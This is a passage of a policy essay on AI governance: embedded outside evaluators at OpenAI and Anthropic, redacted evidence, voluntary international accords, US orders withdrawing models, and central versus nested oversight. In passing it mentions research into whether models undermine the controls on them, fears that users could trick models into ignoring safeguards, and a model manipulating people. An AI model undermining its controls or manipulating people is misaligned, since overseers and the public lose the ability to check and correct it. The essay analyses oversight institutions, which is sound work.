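Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and controls its report's conclusions. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access. Disagreements go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

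Apollo Research will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

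Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's voluntary programme but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's role, mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside their models, looked more like contract work than outside assessment.

Even employee-like access does not mean the public can see the evidence. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

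The British House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information could help other AI developers, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a reason not to publish something was not a reason to refuse to share it with a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

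### Whom should the evaluators answer to?

The monitors in Ostrom's cases answered to the users they watched, who wanted the rules kept. An AI developer may also want honest evaluators, but most of the people a dangerous model could harm are outside the company. If the developers count as the users, these arrangements satisfy the wording of principle 4B but not its purpose. Stern's version for global resources fits better because it requires monitors to answer to everyone affected. None of the evaluators has to answer to a body representing the public.

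*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff, was too close to the company and had no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors get their powers from the law, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings.

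METR's later work shows more independence than Gyges expected. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator controlled by the company would probably have left that out. The weak point is company control over the evidence rather than the conclusions. This was already a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), where participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

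Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or set standards for what evaluators may see. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's growth.

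Groundwater producers in Los Angeles helped pay for a court-appointed watermaster. AI companies could similarly pay into a fund that a court or regulator would use to hire the evaluators. That court or regulator could also read the unredacted reports, which would protect trade secrets without letting the company decide who sees the evidence.

### A polite request or a forced withdrawal

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, but it has no penalties. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and say they will warn one another about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The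 ozone treaty gave outsiders a reason to join by restricting trade with them, whereas the Paris Call has no consequences for those who stay out.

The American government also relies on a voluntary scheme, but it has shown that it can also compel developers. A June 2026 executive order invited developers to give officials access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, and stated that this was not a licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its control over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the government feared users could trick the models into ignoring their safeguards, a risk Anthropic called minimal.

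The models returned on 1 July. Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*, reports that Fable 5 came back with extra safeguards, including one that passes suspicious requests to an older model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary scheme.

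The executive order and the export controls provide no intermediate penalties, such as a warning, a fine or a ban on particular uses, between a voluntary request and the loss of a company's best products. One defence is that a light first penalty suits only offences that a community can survive. Taking water out of turn does not destroy a canal, whereas a model that helped somebody build a biological weapon could do irreparable harm the first time. That risk justifies an emergency power to stop a release, much as the men of Shiwa guarded their dikes all night during a drought, but it does not justify having no milder penalties for lesser breaches or keeping the rules secret from the people they bind.

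### Starting at the top

Two proposals made in late November would add a global level. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which humans would always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to seek agreement on the compact in 2027, when it leads the G20 group of major economies.

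The Philippine irrigators built their federation from the bottom up. A higher level can also come first. The EU's AI Act required each member country to set up authorities to enforce it, but those countries had already accepted that European law binds them. The G20, by contrast, works by consensus and cannot enforce what its members agree to.

The compact would therefore need national laws beneath it. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. Without such a law, a British worker or council would have no obvious way to enforce a promise made at the G20.

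### Where can a complaint go?

If these levels formed a nested system, a problem that a local group could not solve would move up to a body that could. Some routes of this kind exist.

| Complaint | Where it can go | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| A studio hides from a writer that a script came from AI | The guild, then an arbitrator | The arbitrator can order a remedy |
| A German employer uses AI to monitor staff without the works council's consent | A labour court | The court can stop the monitoring |
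| A European firm believes that a model it builds on breaks the AI Act | The European AI Office | The Commission can investigate and fine the developer |
| A Californian learns of a serious incident at an AI company | The state's emergency services office | The office receives the report, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the company broke the law |
| Transluce wants access that OpenAI has refused | OpenAI's executives, then the foundation's safety committee | They can change the decision, or Transluce can publish the refusal |
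| A town thinks that AI is making officials and employers less dependent on people | No body has clear responsibility | The town can lobby or vote |

The strongest routes are for complaints about one identifiable breach of an existing rule. The town's complaint is about gradual disempowerment, in which each employer may have acted legally but their combined actions cause the damage. No one listed in the table is required to assess those actions together.

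The routes are also mostly unconnected. A union that suspects a model of manipulating its members cannot ask METR to investigate. A data cooperative short of computing power cannot appeal as a voter to the officials who allocate supercomputer time. Even a national parliamentary committee could only request METR's evidence by letter.

### One strong authority or many centres?

A single world authority could connect all these complaints to someone with power. Before the current generation of AI existed, Cihon, Maas and Kemp looked at trade, environmental and other treaties to assess the possible advantages and drawbacks of such an authority (*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, 2020).

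The main advantage of a single central body is its authority. The World Trade Organization, for example, became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. When power is divided among several bodies, they can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to phase those down until 2016. A single body also saves money for poorer countries and campaign groups, which cannot afford to send people to a dozen sets of meetings.

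Negotiations among more parties often take longer. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 percent. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. A powerful body may also attract few members, because strict rules put off the countries that would have to change most. To avoid this, negotiators made little of the Paris climate agreement legally binding so that the United States could join, but it has since left.

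The speed of change is one of two developments since 2020 that strengthen the case for central rules. According to White, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Amodei has proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. A developer that slowed down alone would fall behind, so the limit would have to bind all developers.

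Only a few companies can build the most advanced models, and they need enormous numbers of chips. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* cites research that finds computing power unusually easy to govern, because officials can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because a handful of firms make the equipment. This resembles the ozone case, where governments controlled a few factories instead of every refrigerator. However, the need for speed favours a strong national authority more than a global one. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models with a single order, while negotiating a new treaty could take longer than building several generations of AI.

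### Which is easier to capture?

A regulator is captured when it starts to serve the companies it regulates. Cihon and colleagues suggest that one central body could make capture easier, because lobbyists would need to win over only one institution. They add that having many bodies favors rich companies over small charities, because only the companies can send people to every meeting.

Having several regulators protects the public better than having one if a developer must satisfy all of them, but worse if it can choose the most lenient. Suppose a developer has a 20 percent chance of capturing any one regulator, independently of the others. With five regulators, it has only a 0.03 percent chance of capturing all of them but a 67 percent chance of capturing at least one. AI companies are in both positions, because they must follow European law to sell in Europe but can choose where to train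 their models.

Central rules have another weakness for AI. Developers hold most of the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions show, so a new authority would depend on them for information from the start. Its early mistakes could be hard to undo. *From Firms to Computation*, drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, warns that early choices about AI regulation may determine for a long time who gains from the technology. Cihon and colleagues similarly concluded that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than having none. They suggested watching whether the scattered institutions learned to coordinate, and proposed clauses that make a treaty expire or force its members to renegotiate it.

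A nested system could handle different problems at different levels. A works council can tell whether a scheduling program treats nurses fairly, but it cannot inspect the training of a model in another country. A central authority could set limits for the few companies that train the largest models and leave the nurses' rota to the hospital.

Existing institutions divide the work roughly this way, but the lower levels can rarely make the upper ones act. A law could change that, for example by requiring evaluators to investigate whenever 100 works councils or a parliamentary committee asked them to, and to report back to whoever asked.
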